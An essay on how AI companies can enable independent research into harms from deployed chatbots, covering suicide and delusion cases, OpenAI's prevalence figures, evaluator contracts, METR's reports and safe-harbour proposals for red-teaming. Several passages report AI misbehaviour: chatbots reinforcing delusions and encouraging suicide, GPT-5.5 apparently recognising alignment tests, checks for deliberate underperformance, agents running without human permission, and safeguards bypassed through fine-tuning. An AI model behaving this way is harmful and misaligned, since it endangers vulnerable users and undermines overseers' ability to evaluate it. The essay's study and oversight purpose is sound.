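# How AI companies should cooperate with outside research on the harms of their products

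## What outside researchers need from AI companies

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots every week, and some of them come to harm. A chatbot may feed a user's delusions or encourage a user's plans for suicide. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may damage the data of someone who never used it. These are examples of deployed harm, which is harm to users or third parties from an AI system in actual use, as opposed to a danger shown only in a test. An outside researcher is a person or organization that studies a company's AI system without working for the company, such as a university group, a non-profit or a newspaper. The company holds most of the evidence about its product, and outside researchers often need its permission to look for that evidence.

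To find out how often a chatbot makes a user's suicidal crisis worse, for example, a researcher needs to know how many users are in crisis when they talk to it, how often its replies to them are harmful, and how often a harmful reply leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### What an outsider can find out

Public accounts are enough to show that people in crisis turn to chatbots and that some of them die. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A New York Times investigation, which The Decoder summarised, identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during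 conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

Fifty reported cases can't show how common these harms are without the total number they were drawn from. Reporters find the cases that users and families bring to them, so the count omits deaths after which nobody opened the chat history. It also omits conversations after which someone felt better and called a friend.

Outside researchers can learn much more about how the harm comes about when users give them full chat logs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the complete chats of Allan Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness who spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler found several previously unknown facts about the case. Jared Moore of Stanford University and others studied nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and concluded that user and chatbot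 both contribute to a delusion, with the chatbot keeping it going over time. Moore's work drew partly on the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 stories of such spirals. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes both efforts and notes that people choose whether to submit their chats. Researchers can therefore use such a sample to study how these delusions develop, but not to estimate how common they are.

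Researchers can use simulated users to study how chatbots behave. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, published an evaluation in which 157 simulated users, many of them written as difficult edge cases, held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that the group had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, though they would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. This is strong evidence of how a given model treats a given kind of user, but it doesn't show how many such users there are or what happened to them afterwards.

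### A figure outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By June 2026, OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. At that size, the two rates would come to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

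OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers at all. But nobody outside can check them. They come from a detection system that sorts conversations by definitions OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI itself warns that with events this rare, small differences in method can move the result a lot. The arithmetic is easy to see. Let *p* be the true share of users in crisis, *h* the share of those users whom the system catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then

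flagged share = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

A published figure of 0.07% could come from true shares almost three times apart, depending on how accurate the detection system is. In one invented example, the true share is 0.05%, and the system catches 80% of those users and wrongly flags 0.03% of the rest. In another, the true share is 0.14%, and the system catches half of those users and wrongly flags no one. The system would report 0.07% in both cases. OpenAI's post gives neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate, and researchers need both to work out the true share.

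The definitions matter at least as much. An analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which epocrates reported, measured how much chatbot use concerns mental health and found that the answer depends almost entirely on the definition used. A conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, put the share at 0.21%.

Public data cannot yet serve as a check on OpenAI. The AI Observatory, a project of researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions, pooled 24,521 conversations from 5,000 consenting users. If those people resembled ChatGPT's users, we would expect only seven or eight of them to show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, as saying of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source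 to corroborate it".

OpenAI's figures on harmful replies have a different gap. The company estimates that its 2025 update cut the rate of undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but its post gives no starting rate for real conversations. The post does report that compliance rose from 77% to 91% on a test of more than 1,000 hard cases. However, OpenAI picked those cases for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI later reported a further 39% improvement in safe responses for suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, which is also a relative change.

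Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI reviews these chats comes from journalists. The New York Times investigation, which also ran as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. OpenAI (2025) said that parents of teenagers may also be notified when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported on findings that these alerts had failed. Outside researchers can discover such failures with test accounts, but they need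 the company's records to learn how often they happen to real families.

Even complete records would not show whether the chatbot made things worse, because a log doesn't cover what happens after the user closes the window. To find out, researchers need to compare users with similar people who got a different reply, or none. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with emotional harm, but little evidence to support causal claims about whole populations.

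### What the company controls

A researcher who wants to do better than this runs into the company at seven points.

- Accounts and terms of service. Anyone can open an account, but the company can close it, and its terms may forbid the testing.
- Paid programming access, through an interface (an API) that lets a researcher's software send prompts to the model in bulk. Most evaluators work this way, while most consumers use an app with its own safeguards. Transluce needed special access from three companies to compare the two. It found that, apart from banners pointing to crisis services, the apps were not generally safer.
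- Conversation logs. A company can share these raw, or as summaries. With Anthropic's Insights tool, a researcher writes a question, the company's model Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only categories and percentages.
- Experiments on live users. A company could show a reminder to take a break to half of the people in very long sessions and compare what happens next. This is the most direct route to a causal answer, and no outsider can take it alone.
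- Older model versions. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, because the consumer app no longer offers it. Nobody outside can now reproduce what users met in the best-known cases.
- Internal incident records. Members of the US House, in a letter on the website of Rep. Foushee's office, wrote that OpenAI had declined to give police messages that its automated system had flagged, from a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had discussed gun violence. A researcher who wants to count such decisions needs the company's files.
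- The contracts that govern publication, whenever a researcher accepts any of the above on the company's terms.

### Who tests, and when

Evaluations of AI systems come in three kinds. A company runs first-party evaluations itself and contracts outsiders to run second-party evaluations. People independent of the company run third-party evaluations. Independence matters because, as Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained at a 2024 workshop, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

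In practice the categories overlap. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the company's outside evaluations include a network of testers it recruits, assessments by specialist bodies, and independent research, some of which it pays for. Transluce is a third party by any ordinary standard, but it signed legal agreements with the companies whose models it was evaluating.

Much of this testing takes place before release, but it probably can't make later study unnecessary. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw in advance, particularly when people use a system in settings the developers never considered. For example, a tester who looks for mental health harms by writing prompts about therapy will miss most delusional spirals. The founder of the Human Line Project estimates that only about 5% of the spirals in its collection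 began with someone seeking therapy. In a separate set of nine interviews, more than half of the people affected had first come to the chatbot for practical work.

Conversation length is another example. Gizmodo reported that after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that its guardrails degraded during longer interactions. By October 2025 the company had built a sensible new test out of long conversations based on real-world scenarios, but this came after the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome, so somebody has to study the outcomes.

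### Why companies hold back

Companies have some good reasons for limiting researchers' access to chats, and the best is privacy. People tell chatbots things they tell no one else. When the New York Times demanded user chats in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company objected that private conversations would end up with the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants. CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, favours more access for researchers but warns that direct access to chat logs can cause significant privacy problems. It suggests technical remedies such as data clean rooms, where researchers run analyses without taking the data away. People already read some of these chats, so the dispute is about who may read them and with what protection. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described leaked documents showing that humans read users' prompts, some with sensitive personal details,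 to improve OpenAI's models.

Security is a narrower worry. A detailed account of how users get around a safeguard also shows others how to do it. In a pilot that gave three outside groups access to its Insights tool, Anthropic (2026) altered or removed categories that contained this kind of detail, which affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. Companies' internal records may also contain many trade secrets.

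Outside researchers who do not know a product can also harm the company by publishing badly mistaken findings. In the same pilot, the outside groups tried out their questions on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, before running them on Claude data. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

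The company raising these objections has a stake in the result, because it earns more when people keep using the product and it may be a defendant. Axios (2026), in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, reports that OpenAI, Google and others face multiple lawsuits over suicides. Companies can also be suspected of selective disclosure. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) observes that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic conversations, which plainly occur, though the companies may have counted them under a broader category.

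When a company objects to a study, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the objection is fair or merely convenient. A study that MIT researchers did with OpenAI produced troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT, and it gave the company's safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to the Times investigation, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea was set aside for months, until reports of severe harm arrived. The critics may have been right about the study, but outsiders can't tell whether the idea stalled because of the study's design or because breaks would reduce engagement.

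### Four positions

There are four main views on what companies should do.

- Access by agreement: companies should choose researchers they trust and give them data, model access or money under contract.
- Safe harbour: companies or lawmakers should promise that good-faith research will not lead to lawsuits or account suspensions, whether or not the company approved it.
- Access as a legal right: the law should oblige companies to give data to researchers whom a public authority has vetted.
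- Research without company cooperation: researchers should rely on donated chats, test accounts and public records, because a company can withdraw whatever it grants.

Researchers could recheck OpenAI's 0.15% figure only through access by agreement or access as a legal right, because a safe harbour protects testers without giving them the logs. The positions differ on who should choose the researchers and the questions, whether a company may comment on a text before publication or block it, and whether researchers keep their access after an unwelcome finding. They also differ on who sets the scope when the company's own conduct is under investigation, and on how much to fear capture, the drift of researchers towards the interests of the companies they study, which can happen without anyone intending it.

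## Access by agreement: programmes, shared data and publication contracts

In return for access, a researcher often signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep what they learn confidential. Many researchers also accept pre-publication review, a company's contractual right to see a study before it comes out. The company may have only a comment right, which lets it object to the text, or an approval right, which lets it block the study.

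### The case for negotiated access

Supporters of these contracts argue that researchers who see more make fewer mistakes, and that companies will show more only to people who have promised to keep it confidential.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how extra access can change a finding. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave the model a reason to do badly by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which would have reassured a tester who saw only the answers. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the traces in 52% of samples showed signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, while those in the comparison samples showed none. So the good result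 may not carry over to situations where the model doesn't suspect a test.

Contact with the company also helps researchers avoid errors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 when OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test. Nearly all the results in METR's report come from tests run after the warning. Without it, METR could have unknowingly published results from a faulty version.

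In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangers and are also less likely to overstate them, because they can repeat tests and understand the context. This should appeal to companies that worry about badly mistaken findings. At present, evaluators often get days of access rather than weeks.

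Companies also have reasonable grounds for confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can examine a company's safety filters learns how to get round them, and that one who works with several companies may carry knowledge between them. They think companies can probably manage these risks with NDAs, temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends matching access to the purpose of the study, giving the minimum information necessary and requiring confidentiality agreements. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it will let evaluators see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions.

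The evaluator METR sees value in developers sharing technical details in confidence. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model is being tested, and they refer to it by a codename.

These arguments come from work on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, but they probably apply more strongly to harms from products already in use. An outside tester can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but counting the users in crisis requires access to private chats that only the company holds.

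However, the argument that deeper access requires confidentiality only justifies making researchers keep secrets. An NDA can do this by listing what they must not reveal. A company that also wants to approve their conclusions needs a separate justification.

### What companies offer

The largest programmes help scientists use AI and have little to do with its harms. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises 100,000 researchers at selected universities free use of the company's best models through 2027, for work such as protein modelling and grant writing. This is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. The offer is generous, but it shouldn't count as support for independent scrutiny of ChatGPT.

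OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which does cover harms, is much smaller. It gives up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year, for research on topics that include misuse and the effects of AI on society. The credits work only on models that are already public, so recipients can't find out anything that a paying customer couldn't. Recipients must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and a safety researcher whose account OpenAI suspends can appeal through the help centre.

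In June 2026 OpenAI launched a more ambitious scheme, the Economic Research Exchange, which does give researchers internal usage data, subject to approval and an NDA. OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, which would come to $115,000 over a full year. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through an OpenAI review. The review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context", which is vague enough to cover almost any objection. It is unclear from the public terms whether OpenAI can refuse publication outright, so a researcher would have to check the contract.

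The Exchange would be little use for studying mental health harms. Its questions are economic, though one covers how AI affects households outside work, including how people navigate health care. OpenAI also rules out sharing conversation data under any circumstances. A researcher in the Exchange could perhaps learn how often people use ChatGPT at three in the morning, but could not check the company's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

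Anthropic came closer to sharing what such a study needs in its Insights pilot, but it gives its deepest access to people who study other risks. In October 2026 it brought in six METR staff and gave them company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic doesn't pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but can require it to remove certain categories of information. The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. That comparison is a little generous, because a bank does not choose its regulator.

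Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and did not study harm to customers.

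| Scheme | Who selects | What the researcher gets | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI | Free use of its best models | No company review announced |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | OpenAI, every three months | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models | Researcher, within OpenAI's publication policy |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI | Money and usage data, but no conversations | Researcher, through an OpenAI review path |
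| OpenAI testing before release | OpenAI | Unreleased models, sometimes reasoning traces, optional payment | OpenAI must approve |
| METR's pilot with four companies | METR and each company, by agreement | Internal models and non-public information | METR, after company redactions |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's, no payment | METR, after company redactions |

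Redaction here means removing confidential material from a report before publication. The table shows that companies give their deepest access to a few groups that study catastrophic risks, and offer most others credits or economic data. This is rather discouraging for anyone who studies harm from deployed products.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

The best-known exception is a pair of linked studies on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support and companionship, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025.

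OpenAI's part, led by Jason Phang, used the company's own data. His team ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence.

MIT's part, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

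People who used the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower dependence. Across all nine groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

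That last result drew the most attention, though it is the hardest to explain from the trial. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but people chose how long to talk, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT left people better or worse off than not using it.

The trial was also too small to detect the rarest and worst harms. At the weekly rate OpenAI later estimated for possible psychosis or mania, we would expect fewer than one case among the 981 participants. The critics inside OpenAI who called the study too small had a point if they meant harms like these, but it was a reasonable size for studying loneliness.

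The two institutions divided control roughly according to who held the data. OpenAI analysed the conversations on its own platform, and MIT ran the trial with an ethics board's approval. Both papers have authors from both institutions, so neither is strictly third-party research. Outsiders can criticise the method of the log analysis but can't rerun it on the same conversations. Still, the collaboration was a good result for access by agreement. Without OpenAI, researchers could not have compared the trial with an analysis of millions of real chats, and the company put its name to unflattering findings about its product.

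### What OpenAI's contracts require

In November 2025, OpenAI also published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test models before release, in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. The excerpts call the outsider a "Supplier" in some places and a "Researcher" in another, so they probably come from more than one standard contract. The distinction matters because the contracts treat public products differently.

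The publication clause allows testers to use their own work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance permission, and the tester must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. OpenAI explains in the same post that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the company to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. Universities know this problem from their contracts with drug companies that sponsor clinical trials.

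The confidentiality clause is very broad. It covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, customers or research that a tester obtains through the work, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester's findings therefore start out as OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs permission even to tell readers what they signed. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that came from someone else who was free to share it.

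Anything a tester discovers with an unreleased model is confidential, as are the model's outputs. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the proposed date of publication, so a tester can often wait for the launch. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots. If a tester finds that an early version encourages a user's suicide plan, and OpenAI retrains the model before launch, the early version never becomes public and the finding stays confidential. OpenAI could fairly reply that the flaw reached no customers. If the same behaviour appeared in a later product, though, researchers would want to know that the company had seen it before.

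The two-year limit appears in a separate excerpt, which ends the duty of confidentiality two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in less than a year, so by the time a tester could publish a confidential finding about how a model treats people in crisis, most of those people would probably be using a different model.

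In the same excerpt, the term most useful to independent researchers lifts confidentiality from anything in a non-commercial research publication that results from a publicly available version of the technology. The researcher doesn't need OpenAI's approval for this.

How these terms affect a study of a public product depends on which contract, if any, the researchers sign. A university group might want to measure how ChatGPT answers people who describe suicidal thoughts. If the group uses ordinary accounts and signs no research contract, none of these clauses binds it. If it signs a contract with the exception for public versions, the confidentiality terms leave it free to publish its test results. If it instead signs a contract with the publication clause, it needs OpenAI's written approval to publish even results that anyone with an account could have found, because that clause covers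 all the work the group does under the contract, whatever the model.

Suppose OpenAI also gives the group usage logs to estimate how many such users there are. The exception for public versions might not cover the logs, because although they come from a public product, they are also OpenAI's records about its customers, which the confidentiality clause explicitly covers. OpenAI wrote these terms for model testing and might well write others for user data. As published, though, the terms give the company the most control over the evidence that researchers cannot get any other way.

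The payment terms are better. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, in cash or API credits, and states that no payment ever depends on the results, though this appears in the body of the post rather than in the contract excerpts. That rules out the crudest kind of influence. Testers may still wonder who will get the next contract, which is why some groups have policies against taking any company money.

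### METR and the GPT-5 report

METR has worked under an approval right and has been unusually frank about it since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, written after some people took METR for an auditor, states that METR had not audited either model and describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did all of it under NDA, and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It had not seen the final version of GPT-4.

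METR got much more access for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. It could study the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about things METR could not test for itself. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the reasoning helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Supporters of negotiated access have this kind of bargain in mind, and here it produced a better evaluation.

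In exchange for access, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal team approve its report. METR disclosed this in a note on independence, and included a similar note in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. In the later note, METR explains that it and OpenAI informally understood the review to be for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

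Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. He repeated that none of the removals affected the conclusions or the tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight.

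There are good reasons to believe this. METR chose to tell readers about the approval right, and it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free model access from them. It has also criticised a company that gave it non-public material. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

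But readers cannot check it, because they would need to see the missing text to judge whether it matters. For example, METR relied on OpenAI's answers to the checklist for part of its confidence, and the exact wording of such answers can matter a great deal. "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of training that would have this effect" (both sentences are invented). In the Codex-Max report, METR summarised OpenAI's assurances and said it had not independently verified them, so readers have to trust both the summary and the assurances.

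Authors who know that a company will read their draft may also leave things out before the company sees it, and a list of redactions won't show these omissions. In the four-company pilot run by METR, the companies had no right to approve the public text, but they could redact non-public information about themselves and could leave without public notice before approving any such information for release. METR admits in its report that its need for good working relationships affected how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing, but if relationships had some influence even on those omissions, an approval right would probably have some too.

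Cotra (2026) takes the objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is about the risk of losing control of AI. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the science is too young for outsiders to simply certify a company's claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Much the same is true of mental health harms, where estimates depend heavily on how the harm is defined. When experts disagree about how to measure something, readers need to see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

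Some of the terms have changed since GPT-5. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 still needed OpenAI's approval, and METR (2026) repeated its warning about oversight. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) approved the final wording. Anthropic could also veto or redact METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their conclusions did not change.

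The October arrangement removed the veto, and the following month METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can check even less of this assessment than of the GPT-5 report, but they know roughly how much is missing.

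Anthropic said those redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason to redact details of how a company does its research, but a much weaker reason to withhold most findings about harm from deployed products. A rival would learn very little about building a better model from the number of users whose delusions a chatbot made worse. A company that shares chat logs would still need to check a draft for details that could identify someone, but it could do that without any right to approve the conclusions.

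## Safe harbour: protecting research the company did not approve

Researchers who sign no contract with a company keep control of what they publish, but their tests may break its terms of service. For example, a group studying how a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers has to write to it as a suicidal teenager, perhaps thousands of times. This can look to the company like a child in danger, or like someone trying to defeat the safeguards, and it may close the account. In principle it could also sue. Supporters of a safe harbour want companies to promise not to close accounts or sue over good-faith research, whether or not they approved it beforehand.

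### The case for protection without permission

Terms of service tend to deter the wrong people. A scammer who loses an account opens another one. An academic may need the same account for all her other work, and may have to explain herself to a university lawyer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that honest researchers will then stay away from the flaws that malicious users go on exploiting. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

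Asking for permission first doesn't solve this, because the company then chooses who studies it. In informal discussions, the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes never heard back. The paper says this may be partly due to a backlog of applications, but applicants who never get an answer can't do the research, whatever the reason.

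Permission also matters more for chatbots than it did for earlier products. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public. The leading chatbots mostly require an account, and only the user sees the replies, so a company can shut a researcher out almost completely by closing their account.

Outsiders who test products after release have also found many problems. Longpre and colleagues list studies showing that safeguards fail in less widely used languages, that chatbots can leak private data, and that customers can remove a model's safety training with the company's own customisation service. A company should want to know about these problems, and its own safety team is probably too small to find every problem that hundreds of millions of users will run into.

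### From software security to chatbots

The idea comes from computer security, where companies slowly learned that they would rather have a well-meaning hacker report a flaw than have an attacker exploit it. Many now practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw to the company first and publishes it after an agreed time. Some also run bug bounties, which pay for such reports. The custom is not universal. In 2021 the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had flagged a security flaw in a state website. A year later the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

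In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook for a similar safe harbour. Facebook's terms prohibited automated data collection and fake accounts, both of which journalists and academics used to study what the site showed people. The institute wanted an exception for public-interest projects that protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt the exception, and in 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform.

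Abdo and others at the institute developed the proposal further in 2022. They argued mainly that a safe harbour should set conditions on how people do research, but not on who may do it. A freelance journalist who follows the rules would get the same protection as a professor.

Longpre and colleagues brought the idea of a safe harbour to AI in March 2024, together with an open letter that gathered hundreds of signatures. They extended "good faith" beyond security to research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids users to elicit. This matters most for harms from products already in use. A chatbot that encourages a delusion has no security hole in the usual sense, so a promise that covers only security research would not protect someone who tests for this behaviour.

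### The legal safe harbour

A legal safe harbour is a promise that good-faith research won't lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. A company can only promise not to sue researchers itself. Longpre and colleagues suggest wording in which the company promises not to bring or threaten legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The company also treats their access as authorised, waives any terms of service that would forbid the research, and agrees that if someone else sues them, it will say publicly that they acted in good faith.

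In return, researchers must test only the systems that the policy covers and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. They must report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

The 90-day period makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing early helps attackers exploit the flaw before the company can fix it. It makes less sense for a finding that a chatbot reinforces paranoia. Few people could use that finding to hurt anyone, and users and their families may want to know it straight away. A company could reasonably ask for a shorter period here, mainly to check for errors and begin a fix.

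The hardest question is who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024 both Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over this judgment. This gives little protection to someone who has just embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge. Under their proposal, researchers accused of breaking the rules could justify their conduct in court. That is fairer, but the expense of a lawsuit may still worry a doctoral student, even if she would probably win.

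### What US law forbids

Two American laws cause most of the worry. The first, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. It's unclear how far the law applies to someone who types unusual prompts into a chatbot through an account she is allowed to use. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people who are allowed to access information do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling probably helps most chatbot testers, but it doesn't settle every case.

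When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in 2024 that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against the copyright claim, not suing under the hacking law, but researchers could easily take the argument as a warning.

The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing digital locks that control access to copyrighted work. Congress wrote it with works such as copy-protected films in mind, but software is also copyrighted, and a company might argue that its safeguards are a lock. The government considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

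The Librarian of Congress rejected a proposed exemption for this research from the law on digital locks in October 2024, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as closed accounts and restrictive terms, came from the companies' control of their own services and not from that law. An exemption would therefore not have removed them. If the Office was right, account suspensions are a bigger practical problem than lawsuits, and companies could fix much of that problem without waiting for Congress.

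A company can't remove every risk to researchers. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and its safe harbour promise doesn't bind its suppliers or users. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even to show that a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments address these cases through clear guidance or legislation.

### The technical safe harbour

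A technical safe harbour is a company's promise not to suspend accounts or block access because of good-faith research. The company will make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for this research, will offer a transparent appeal, and will restore any account it closed by mistake. It also agrees not to limit research merely because the results may go against its interests.

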